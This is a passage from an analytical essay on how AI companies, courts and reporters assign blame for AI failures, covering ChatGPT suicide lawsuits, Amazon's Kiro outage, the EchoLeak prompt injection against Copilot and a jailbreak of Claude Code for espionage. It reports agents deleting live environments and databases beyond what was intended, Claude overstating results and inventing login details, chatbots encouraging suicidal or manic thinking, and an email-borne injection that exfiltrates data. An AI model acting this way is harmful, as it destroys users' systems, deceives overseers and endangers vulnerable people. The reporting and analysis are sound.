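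On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy granted a request to coordinate 12 suits, including the Raines'. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that he paused them until a trial judge was assigned. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) calls them the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases". Tech Justice Law, which represents plaintiffs, stresses in its *Case Update* the shared claim that GPT-4o is a defective product. The judge coordinated the cases because they raise common questions, but he made no finding about the model.

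In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself. He ruled that the state cases would not resolve all the claims, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither his ruling nor Murphy's decided whether misuse excuses OpenAI or whether ChatGPT caused a death.

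In June, a mother blamed ChatGPT's design for her daughter's suicide (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*), and Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had deceived consumers (Florida Attorney General, *Complaint*, 2026). The US Federal Trade Commission has also opened an inquiry into chatbots' effects on children. In July, *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) described a lawsuit over GPT-4o by a man with bipolar disorder, who says that the chatbot encouraged his manic thinking.

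OpenAI also relied on foreseeability in September, when it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned. Knowing what one person intends matters for a duty to warn or intervene, while knowing that some users will ask for dangerous help matters for how a company should design its product. The Raines make claims of both kinds, which is why the 377 flagged messages are important to their case.

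Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more suits on 16 October and expected them to join the coordinated cases. Two plaintiffs say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis. The third suit concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old. His family's lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into conversations about life as suffering. If the evidence supports this, OpenAI will find it harder to rely on earlier risk factors or on a user's attempts to get past its safeguards. In November another plaintiff sued over an alleged plan to murder a husband, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. The user's own intentions are likely to matter more in that dispute.

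## Amazon's Kiro, December 2025: "user error, not AI error"

Amazon has also blamed a user for a failure involving its AI, but this user was one of its own engineers. In December 2025, part of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing division, stopped working in mainland China. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused the outage. Amazon replied that the cause was "user error, not AI error".

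### Two accounts of one outage

Kiro writes software and can also run commands on the systems it works on. Amazon launched it in July 2025, uses it internally and sells it by subscription. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* summarises the newspaper's account, which came from four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and that it determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment", the set-up in which a program runs. The outage lasted 13 hours.

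According to Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans*, two people normally have to approve what Kiro proposes. But this engineer had unusually broad permissions, and Kiro inherited them as an extension of the engineer, so it could make the change without approval.

Amazon published a rebuttal within a day. It blamed "misconfigured access controls", specifically a misconfigured role, which in AWS is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. It said the same issue could occur with any developer tool, "AI powered or not", or with manual action. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and no customer had asked about it.

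The two accounts have a good deal in common:

| Question | The Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an interruption? | Yes, for 13 hours | Yes, a "brief" one |
| Did it involve an AI tool? | Yes, Kiro | Yes, by "coincidence" |
| Were the permissions too broad? | Yes | Yes |
| What did Kiro do? | It deleted and recreated an environment | No answer |
| What was the cause? | Engineers let Kiro act without intervention | A misconfigured role |
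| Was there a second incident? | Yes, also with AI tools | Not in AWS |

Amazon's rebuttal has Kiro's name in the title but never describes what Kiro did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that the company neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. Amazon called another of the newspaper's claims "entirely false", so it would probably have denied the deletion too if that claim had been wrong. The lack of a denial is only weak evidence that the deletion happened.

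The claim that Amazon called false was about the second incident. Employees had told the Financial Times that AI tools had been at the centre of at least two disruptions in recent months. Amazon's rebuttal denied that a second event had "impacted AWS", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in Amazon. So the company accepts that there was a second incident but disputes where it happened. An AWS statement in TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* said that new safeguards followed "these events", though the plural may just be loose wording. Of these accounts, only The Standard, carrying a Reuters report, placed both outages in December.

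The size of the December outage is also in dispute. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* quotes Amazon saying it affected one of its two regions in mainland China. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, says Cost Explorer went down for the whole Chinese part of AWS and that "one of 39 regions" understates the outage. Quinn, who writes a newsletter about AWS, also names the AWS tool through which Kiro supposedly carried out the deletion, but gives no source.

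Amazon posted an internal post-mortem, according to The Decoder, but TechRadar reports that the company never shared it publicly. So outsiders can't check what the engineer asked Kiro to do, whether Kiro had any sign that the environment was live, or whether anybody saw the command before it ran.

### Could a person have done the same?

Amazon is right that this type of failure does not require AI. Engineers deleted live systems by mistake long before coding agents existed, and ordinary automation can do more damage. In October 2025, a 15-hour AWS outage disrupted Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software rather than on user error.

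An outage like the one in December can happen without AI, but that does not rule out AI as the cause when there is evidence that an AI tool was involved. Gizmodo concedes that a person could have made Kiro's error, but says that no person did so in this case.

A fairer comparison would replace Kiro with a competent engineer who had the same permissions and faced the same original problem. If the engineer would also have deleted the environment, the use of AI made little difference and "coincidence" is a reasonable description. If the engineer would have tried a smaller repair, both the broad permissions and Kiro's choice were necessary for the outage.

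Engineers often delete a test environment and build a new one, because starting afresh can be quicker than finding the fault. Doing this to a live system is much riskier, so whether Kiro's choice made sense depends largely on what information it had.

Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, describes a better-documented case. Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when the agent erased the live site and a database with years of course material. A setup mistake on his new laptop had caused the automation to misidentify what was real and what was safe to delete. Grigorev also blamed himself for letting the agent make and carry out the changes from start to finish. The faulty setup explains much of what the agent did. If a similar mistake had affected Kiro, Amazon could have strengthened its claim of user error by saying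 so.

The word "could" also leaves out how often a mistake happens. Suppose an engineer wrongly deletes a live system once in 100,000 tasks and an agent once in 1,000. Either could make the mistake, but giving the task to the agent makes it a hundred times more likely. Nobody has published such rates for Kiro, but there is some reason to suspect a difference. *We may be flying blind* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a warning, in a paper from AWS itself, that unsupervised agents tend to reason themselves into trouble.

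Even Amazon's claim about manual action depends on whether the engineer could have made the change without approval, and press reports differ on this. TechRadar suggests that human workers' changes usually went through an approval that Kiro's did not. If so, that step would probably have stopped a person who tried the same thing by hand. Gizmodo's version implies that this engineer could have pushed the change through alone. Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems only after the outage. Both that timing and Amazon's own argument favour Gizmodo's version.

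### Whose error it was

When OpenAI blames a user, it means somebody outside the company. In the Kiro case, the user was an Amazon employee, and Amazon had also developed the tool and deployed it on its own systems. Amazon did not build every part of Kiro, and by August 2026 its models included some from Anthropic and OpenAI. "User error" therefore keeps the responsibility inside Amazon, but shifts it to an employee and away from a product the company sells.

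Agents also make it harder to say who the user is. A chatbot user reads the answer and decides what to do with it, but an engineer who gives Kiro a task may see nothing until the work is finished, because the agent issues the commands itself under the engineer's permissions. The system that receives a delete command checks only whether those permissions allow it. If the engineer neither asked for the deletion nor saw the command, it seems odd to call the deletion the engineer's error. The human mistake came earlier, when somebody gave the role overly broad permissions or let the agent work without supervision.

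Amazon has not disclosed who set up the role. It said that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", which suggests that someone else may have granted them. It also told CRN that Kiro requests authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. Amazon has not explained whether the engineer turned the default off, approved the deletion without reading the request, or had a role so broad that the request was unnecessary.

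In each of these versions, the fault lies partly in permissions or supervision, which makes it a deployment decision, like the furniture shop's missing filter. "Decision" may be too strong a word if the broad role was an oversight. But a senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that the outages were "small but entirely foreseeable". If so, the managers who allowed agents to work this way are more responsible than the engineer on duty.

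### The case for limiting permissions

Amazon has a much better argument about the fix. Software outside the model enforces permissions and blocks a forbidden command no matter how the agent arrived at it, while better training only makes a bad command less likely. Andrew Cornwall, an analyst at Forrester, drew a similar distinction when he described AI guardrails to TechTarget as "suggestions rather than hard boundaries".

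Limits on permissions also work when nobody understands why an agent misbehaved, and they protect against people too. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally be unable to run commands in production, with or without AI. Limits can also help against attackers. In 2025 a malicious prompt got into an extension for Amazon Q, another Amazon AI assistant, and AWS traced this to an access token with an overly broad scope.

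Kiro's developers have since described an agent that works under limits of this kind. Somarouthu (2026), in *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, writes that 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data, and that the team can put the rest behind an approval step. In one incident, the agent produced a diagnosis in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call decided what to do. An agent that can only read cannot delete an environment, even if it wrongly concludes that it should. The restriction hinders this agent little because diagnosis is mostly reading, but it would hinder an agent whose job is to change things more.

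Peer review, the one new safeguard Amazon named, is less dependable than restricting permissions because a busy reviewer can approve a change without checking it properly. SonarSource, which sells a code-checking tool, surveyed 1,100 developers. According to TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people rely on AI so much that "they stop reviewing the code altogether". Quinn adds that Amazon has been laying off thousands of the people needed for such reviews. Still, a second engineer would have had a decent chance of noticing a command to delete a live environment.

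Amazon could fix its own problem this way without learning anything about Kiro's judgment. But customers who buy the agent have to set up their own roles, and some will do it badly. They have good reason to want to know whether Kiro tends to delete live environments when it encounters a fault.

### Pressure to use Kiro

Amazon's leadership reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and tracked how many did. Gizmodo also reported that the company steered staff towards Kiro and away from competitors such as Claude Code, which some engineers preferred. The target is a plausible background cause, since it may have encouraged people to give Kiro work they would otherwise have done themselves. But the evidence for this is thin, because nobody has reported why this engineer used Kiro, and anyone can meet a weekly target with harmless tasks.

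Later reports suggest that some employees felt pressure to use AI. In May 2026 Amazon closed KiroRank, an internal leaderboard of AI use, after employees gave agents pointless work to improve their ranking, according to heise's *Too much tokenmaxxing?*. One employee told 404 Media about cheating after managers complained of too little AI use. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon had told staff this kind of usage would not count in performance reviews, but that several employees worried that managers were watching it anyway.

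Amazon said employees had created the leaderboard and that it was never an official tool. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, reportedly asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI". *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November the company had revised its guidelines for software engineers to put results for customers ahead of how much AI they use. All of this came months after the outage, so it is weak evidence of what the engineer was thinking in December.

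### The retail outages of March 2026

Amazon published a second rebuttal less than three weeks after its first. Its shopping website had suffered four severe incidents in a week, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). In one, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. The Financial Times had seen two versions of a document for a meeting on 10 March. The earlier version listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted this before the meeting. They may have done so because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

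In the second rebuttal, Amazon stated that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code and that AWS was not affected. Amazon said an engineer in that incident had followed "inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki", but called the cause "unrelated to AI".

These two claims are hard to reconcile. If the tool had given good advice, the engineer presumably would not have made the mistake, so the advice was a but-for cause. The outdated wiki and the engineer's trust in the tool were probably but-for causes too. Amazon emphasised its own systems, which had let the error have "broader impact than it should have". Those systems may well be the most useful thing to repair, but the advice is still relevant. The case for AI as a cause is stronger here than in the Kiro outage, because Amazon itself describes what the AI did.

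The denial about AI-written code is also narrower than the claim in the internal document, which was about "AI-assisted" changes. A change can be AI-assisted even if a person typed every line, following a chatbot's advice.

The two sides also disagreed about the remedy. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this. But according to internal documents that CNBC obtained, Treadwell had written that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established, and that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme that applies to software changes in general across about 335 systems. This fits Amazon's view that the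 checks matter more than who or what proposes the change.

Quinn cannot remember AWS demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of an ordinary outage, and concludes that Amazon is protecting AI's reputation. He may be right about the motive, but some of the coverage needed correcting. OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), another AI-written entry in the incident monitor, attributes severe outages in both the online store and AWS to code changes made with AI. Amazon denies that AWS was involved, and admits only that AI contributed one piece of bad advice in the store's case.

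## Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025: an attack recorded as a product vulnerability

In 2025 researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose a company's private data. Microsoft published a one-sentence summary that mentions both an attacker and a flaw in its own product. Amazon treated user error and AI error as mutually exclusive, but people who work in computer security usually don't argue this way.

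### Instructions in an email

Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. To answer an employee's question, it retrieves relevant emails and files and passes them to a language model. Researchers at Aim Security, a start-up, spent about three months working out how Copilot functions, and in January 2025 they reported a flaw they called EchoLeak.

The attack is a prompt injection, in which an outsider sends an employee an innocent-looking email containing text meant for Copilot. If Copilot reads the email while it has access to the company's documents, it may follow that text as if the employee had written it, and the sender can receive private information. The employee doesn't have to click on anything. Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* lists what an attacker could have obtained, including the employee's whole chat history with Copilot and any files Copilot had fetched.

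Microsoft had several defenses against such attacks, and Aim's researchers got past all of them. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that the repair took five months. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, then found related problems in May. It made the repair on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Cybersecurity Dive there was no evidence that anyone had been targeted. This doesn't prove that no one was attacked, because only Microsoft could search its own records, and the attack could hide the source of the instructions from the victim. But Aim sells protection against this kind of attack, so it would have had good reason to mention a victim if it knew of one.

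Customers could have prevented the attack by setting Copilot to ignore email from outside their organisation. According to Aim Labs, the default probably left most organisations at risk. Microsoft's choice of default and each customer's choice to keep it were both deployment decisions, though few customers can have known the risk.

### What goes into a CVE entry

EchoLeak's official name is CVE-2025-32711. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that gives each security flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. Approved organisations write the entries, often the company that makes the product, and Microsoft wrote the entry for EchoLeak.

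The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product "that can be exploited", with harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability. Under this definition, the weakness is in the product, though exploiting it requires an attacker. Each CVE entry must also give the vulnerability's type or cause. The attacker and the weakness are both but-for causes, but the entry focuses on the weakness, which the product's maker can remove. The list is meant to help prevent a repeat, not to settle blame or compensation.

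Microsoft had the most to lose from a high severity score, but it rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database gave it 7.5. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the entry, includes both scores and shows where they differ. Both scores are based on an easy attack that requires no password or action by the victim. Microsoft also judged that the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component and that an attacker might alter some data.

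The score measures what an attack could do, so a flaw can score 9.3 without having harmed anybody. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes lists of vulnerabilities, which describe potential weaknesses, from incident databases, which describe what happened.

Even when people agree that the weakness is in the product, it can be unclear what kind of weakness it is. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that Microsoft first classified EchoLeak as "command injection". Microsoft later moved it to a broader category of injection flaws. In June 2026, Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) used the narrower label again for another Copilot flaw. Both labels come from older software and fit a language model poorly, since any sentence it reads might be an instruction.

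The standard list of weaknesses now has an entry for prompts, but the entry's guidance, which CIRCL reproduces, warns that the root cause of an indirect prompt injection or a jailbreak may be a different weakness. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak as an example of how an attacker can benefit when an agent has more access than it needs, which would make EchoLeak partly a permissions fault.

Under the rules, unsafe default settings should also count as vulnerabilities, but well-documented changes that an authorised user makes should not. If the engineer in the Kiro outage had switched off the agent's usual request for permission, that change would not qualify for a CVE entry. The CVE list is of little help with that outage anyway, because nobody attacked Amazon.

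### When no repair is complete

The convention works best when a weakness has a definite fix. A programmer corrects a faulty line of code, the entry lists the first safe version, and customers can check whether they have it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never have such a fix, and Gruss called its cause a "basic design flaw" in AI agents. Microsoft closed the route that Aim had found, but the underlying weakness remained.

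Similar attacks succeeded before EchoLeak and have succeeded since. Willison's *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* calls it a variant of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In June 2026 researchers disclosed SearchLeak, which also used prompt injection to reach data in Copilot but required the victim to click a link (ThaiCERT, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, 2026). Microsoft's fix for CVE-2025-32711 does not show that Copilot is now immune to malicious email.

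The rules leave some room for this. If a fix is incomplete, the remaining weakness can receive a new number or share the old one. Under another rule, getting past an "inherently imperfect" detection method should not usually count as a vulnerability. A filter that looks for malicious instructions is arguably such a method, so fooling it would not usually qualify for an entry unless doing so let an attacker steal somebody's email.

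NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* goes further and argues that models should almost never have their own entries. It compares a model to a database that runs a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies in the application that let the query through. On this view, an entry for a model would only repeat that all models are open to certain attacks, without identifying anything to fix. NVIDIA makes one possible exception, for a model deliberately corrupted during training. According to CVE Board minutes, a working group on AI also thought most problems arise in applications.

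This fits EchoLeak fairly well, since Microsoft repaired its product and nobody reported that it had to train a new model. But the comparison with a database goes too far. Developers train models to resist malicious instructions, and some models resist much better than others. If two models are used in the same application and one discloses data ten times as often, the application can't explain the difference. NVIDIA also develops models, so it benefits from a rule that directs complaints away from model developers.

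### What vendors count as a vulnerability

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of security flaws. More than a third had no channel for them, and only 48 mentioned AI risks in their policies. Among policies that addressed these risks, 71% accepted reports of prompt injection, but only 27% accepted reports of jailbreaks and 17% accepted reports of hallucinations (false statements that a model makes up).

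The large companies draw similar lines. Under Microsoft's current scale, a prompt injection that steals another user's data is "critical" if it requires no action from the victim and "important" if the victim must click. Microsoft assesses harmful content separately and gives it no severity rating. OpenAI (2025) excludes jailbreaks and hallucinations from its CVE policy and asks people to report them through other channels, though it calls them "AI model safety vulnerabilities". Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* accepted injections that harm another user and excluded jailbreaks in a person's own session. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that Google's newer scheme excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. It describes these as content problems, so the exclusion may not cover an injection that steals data.

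There are good reasons to separate the two. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot in their own session doesn't obtain anyone else's data. A jailbreak can also have endless variants, and developers often fix it with more training rather than by correcting a line of code.

However, Piao and colleagues compared the policies with 320 public incidents involving the same vendors and found that vendors concentrate on technical flaws, while most incidents concern content. Tay's slurs, Grok's images of undressed women and ChatGPT's replies to Adam Raine would all be content issues on Microsoft's current scale. The copied Times articles might qualify as "training data reconstruction", but Microsoft rates that as low severity when the data is public, because the scale measures lost secrecy, not copyright infringement.

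A security flaw can therefore get a number, a score and a public entry under the product's name, while a jailbreak usually gets none of these. This may be one reason companies find it easy to describe jailbreaks as something users do. However, OpenAI generally gives no CVE number to security flaws on its own servers, so a flaw like EchoLeak in ChatGPT might never have been listed. Heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* reports that Microsoft published an entry after repairing Copilot, purely for transparency.

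### Intentional and unintentional failures

Security researchers also sort AI failures by whether somebody meant to cause them. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019), by Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard, calls a failure intentional if an adversary was trying to subvert the system, for example by poisoning its training data. It calls a failure unintentional if the system produced a formally correct but unsafe result, as when a program earns its reward in a way its designers never wanted.

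The distinction between intentional and accidental failures helps a security team know whether to expect an opponent who will deliberately look for the one case that the tests missed. Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) wrote a companion guide for sorting reports of AI flaws, and it covers only intentional failures. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy for AI agents instead separates security failures from safety failures, but the company's current policy still uses the older division, attributing harmful content to "system malfunctions or malicious use".

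"Intentional" describes what the attacker wanted but doesn't identify what was wrong with the system. A Twitter user discovered Tay's repeat command by accident, and within minutes people on 4chan were using it on purpose. The weakness was the same, but the failure went from being classified as unintentional to intentional.

The split also leaves out the company's intentions. People who asked Grok to undress a classmate acted intentionally, but that label doesn't cover xAI's decision to release the tool after rating the risk as low. The flattery in OpenAI's update was unintentional, but the company launched the update despite its testers' unease. A person in crisis who gives a chatbot a false reason for a question fits neither category well. Whether the weakness was foreseeable and how hard it would have been to remove are separate questions.

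### Claude and the espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to spy on companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic said that the group tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases, and that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions.

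Anthropic accurately described this as misuse, since the hackers were using the agent's working functions to break into other people's systems. But Anthropic also wrote that they had jailbroken Claude by hiding the purpose of the work and pretending to test defences for a legitimate security firm, so the campaign was also an attack on Claude's safeguards.

EchoLeak and the espionage campaign both depended on deceiving an AI system, but EchoLeak led to a CVE entry and the campaign to a report about hackers. The main difference is that with EchoLeak an outsider would have turned Copilot against the person using it, whereas in the espionage campaign the attackers were the users and the victims were organisations that may never have dealt with Anthropic. Nobody broke into Anthropic's systems, so there was no vulnerability in the usual sense, even though its safeguards had failed.

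Anthropic had a reasonable defence. Honest security testers ask for much of the same help, and a model that refused all such requests would be useless for protecting networks. Claude could not easily check who its users were. Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the campaign, and the company then banned the accounts, notified the victims and worked with the authorities.

Many critics suspected the story was exaggerated. The security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everybody else does. Others complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let defenders check its account or look for the same intruders. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of frightening people to get its open-source competitors regulated. Anthropic admitted that Claude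 had sometimes overstated its results or invented login details, which gives some support to the doubts about Claude's effectiveness.

How much Claude's weak safeguards mattered depends on whether these criticisms are right. If Claude contributed little, as the sceptics say, the hackers could probably have managed with ordinary tools, and the safeguards hardly mattered. Anthropic's claim that Claude did most of the work would make the failure of those safeguards a much more important cause, which reflects worse on the company's own protections.

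A false claim to be a security tester is also probably the first thing a hacker would try. How much that counts against Claude depends on how hard the group had to work, but Anthropic did not publish the conversations or say how often Claude had refused. It said it had improved its detection of such activity, which should make similar attacks harder.

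## How companies, reporters and the public choose a cause

As EchoLeak and the espionage campaign illustrate, companies have some choice about which cause to put first. The disputes over Tay, ChatGPT's copying, Grok, GPT-4o, Kiro and Copilot cover nine separate events:

| Event | Company's first explanation | Later explanation | Rival account | Evidence the company released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
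| Tay | Tay was still learning | A coordinated attack on a vulnerability | Poor testing before launch | Nothing about the vulnerability |
| Copied Times articles | A rare bug, and misuse | The Times paid someone to hack ChatGPT | The model had memorised articles | Test results and counts from chat logs |
| Grok on South Africa | An unauthorised change to its instructions | None | Weak controls at xAI | The time of the change, but not its wording |
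| Grok's antisemitic posts | A model too compliant with users | Old code that revived old instructions | Training also contributed | The suspect instructions, but no test results |
| Grok's sexualised images | Users who asked for illegal content | "Adversarial users" who got past safeguards | A release without proper risk assessment | Privacy assessments, given to a regulator |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Too much weight on short-term feedback | Several training changes, and a wrong decision to launch | Little dispute | A detailed account of training and tests |
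| Adam Raine's death | Safeguards can weaken in long chats | His misuse of ChatGPT | Defective design | Transcripts, given to the court under seal |
| Kiro outage | User error | The same | Kiro chose to delete a live environment | The service and region affected |
| EchoLeak in Copilot | A flaw that an attacker could exploit | The same | Little dispute | A short public entry and a severity score |

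In the disputes over Tay, the Times articles and Adam Raine's death, Microsoft and OpenAI blamed users more as time passed. Lawyers wrote the later explanation in both OpenAI disputes, which may account for part of the shift. In the dispute over Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI first blamed users and the model, then its own code.

The companies also tended to publish more when they blamed their own work. OpenAI described its reward signals in some detail, and xAI quoted the instructions it held responsible for the antisemitic posts. Microsoft and xAI gave less detail when they blamed users. Microsoft never described the vulnerability in Tay, and xAI did not tell the Canadian commissioner how many people had evaded Grok's filters and how many had only had to ask. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such details, since publishing them could help the next attacker or expose private conversations.

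Amazon breaks the pattern because it blamed a mistake inside the company but kept its post-mortem private. OpenAI also breaks it in the Times case, because it blamed a user but released detailed figures. Those figures cover how often ChatGPT copies articles, but not how the newspaper's tester worked. Nine events are too few to establish a rule, and all nine drew publicity, so companies may explain less publicized failures differently.

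### What a company gains from each explanation

The communication scholar W. Timothy Coombs developed situational crisis communication theory to help organisations protect their reputations. He sorts crises by how much the public is likely to hold the organisation responsible. In the victim group, the organisation is also harmed, as when a stranger tampers with its product. In the accidental group, it caused harm unintentionally, typically because equipment failed. The preventable group includes crises in which the organisation broke the law or knowingly took a risk, or in which its staff made errors they would have avoided by doing their work properly.

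Coombs advises an organisation to accept more responsibility the further its crisis is from the victim group. An excuse may be enough after an accident, but a preventable crisis calls for an apology and compensation. If the organisation has had similar crises before, the public judges it more harshly, treating a victim more like the cause of an accident and an accident more like carelessness.

An attack puts an AI company in the victim group, a technical error in the accidental group and a reckless deployment decision in the preventable group. If companies cared only about their reputations, they would blame attackers when they could, technical errors when they couldn't, and their own decisions only as a last resort.

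In responding to the sexualised images, X and xAI presented themselves as victims of people who had abused their tool. xAI's explanation for the South Africa posts also presented the company as a victim, this time of someone on its own staff. But xAI had given a similar explanation in February, and Coombs's theory predicts that a repeat would protect the company less.

Microsoft's response to Tay only partly fits Coombs's scheme. Peter Lee described an attack, which Coombs would put in the victim group, but then apologised and took full responsibility, as Coombs advises for the preventable group. OpenAI went further after a GPT-4o update made the model flatter users, and admitted that launching the update had been the wrong decision. Users had already noticed the flattery, so a denial would probably have failed. Microsoft's vulnerability entry for EchoLeak followed security-industry routine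 and had little to do with managing a crisis.

Amazon's explanation is the hardest to fit to Coombs's theory. Coombs counts staff errors as preventable and equipment failures as accidents, so a company thinking only of its general reputation should have preferred "AI error" to "user error", but Amazon blamed user error. Amazon sells Kiro, and customers may forgive a badly configured role more easily than an agent that deletes live systems. Amazon may also have believed its explanation. The theory describes how an explanation affects a company's reputation, so a good fit is not evidence that the company is lying.

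### Why a hostile user stands out

People with no stake in the dispute are also likely to notice the user first. *Causation in the Law*, by the legal scholars H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, describes how courts and ordinary people pick one cause out of many by looking for something abnormal. Every house fire needs oxygen, but people blame the dropped cigarette because the oxygen is always there. They would blame the oxygen if the fire broke out in a factory that deliberately keeps oxygen out of its process.

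Hart and Honoré also found that people look for a free and deliberate human act. Once they find one, they tend to stop looking and treat whatever came before it as background. Later experiments supported this, according to the literature review in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026).

The philosophers Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser showed in 2008 that breaking a rule can have a similar effect. In their story, a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative staff may take them and professors may not, but both regularly do. A professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen, and the receptionist then has none left to write down an important message. Participants generally agreed that the professor had caused the problem and disagreed that the assistant had. Since both groups regularly took pens, the rule explains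 the difference.

A user who attacks an AI system stands out on all these grounds, because he acts on purpose, on a particular day, and usually against the terms of use. A design choice that has been in place for some time looks more like a background condition, as oxygen does in a fire. The furniture shop had operated without the filter every day before the incident, and nobody outside the shop knew of a rule that required it. Grok had been able to edit photographs of strangers for months before the surge in December 2025.

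The company also writes the terms of use, so it has some control over who counts as the rule-breaker. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, a survey of 250 people, suggests that such rules influence whom people blame. Participants held drivers responsible even for crashes that the drivers could not reasonably have avoided, and they referred to the user manual. However, 201 of them never or rarely drove such a car, so they may not have known how hard it is to supervise one. OpenAI's terms of use and Amazon's remark that users configure Kiro's permissions could lead people to blame users in the same way.

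Hart and Honoré allowed for exceptions when somebody provides an opportunity that others commonly exploit. A night watchman who leaves the gate open cannot blame everything on the burglar, because keeping burglars out was his job. The Canadian commissioner reasoned in much the same way about Grok, and the Raines make a similar argument about ChatGPT. If a company had a duty to expect such users, its choice of safeguards should be treated as a main cause alongside what the user did.

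### What reporters have to go on

On the first day, a reporter usually has the company's statement, some screenshots and perhaps a leak, but rarely the logs, the instructions or the code. After a man who had consulted ChatGPT blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel, Lazzaro (2025), in *Two misuses of popular AI tools spark the question*, asked how far the tool was to blame. The police had described some of the man's questions, but nobody had published ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the chatbot had warned him against harmful or illegal activities. Without the answers, Lazzaro could discuss only the general question of whether chatbots make dangerous information too easy to get.

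Leaks can correct a company's account of a failure, but leakers choose what to disclose. The public might never have heard of Kiro's part in the December outage without the Financial Times's sources, but readers then had to decide whether to believe anonymous employees or a company with a commercial interest in its product.

Reporters seem to have relied more on prominent speakers as AI became bigger news. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) compared 5,846 articles from 18 popular news sites, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's launch. Software labelled the role that AI and other participants played in each sentence about AI. After the launch, a larger share of these sentences reported what somebody had said, and a larger share mentioned executives or political leaders. The study covers AI news in general,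 so it can't show how often reporters repeated a company's explanation of a failure.

### Who does what in a headline

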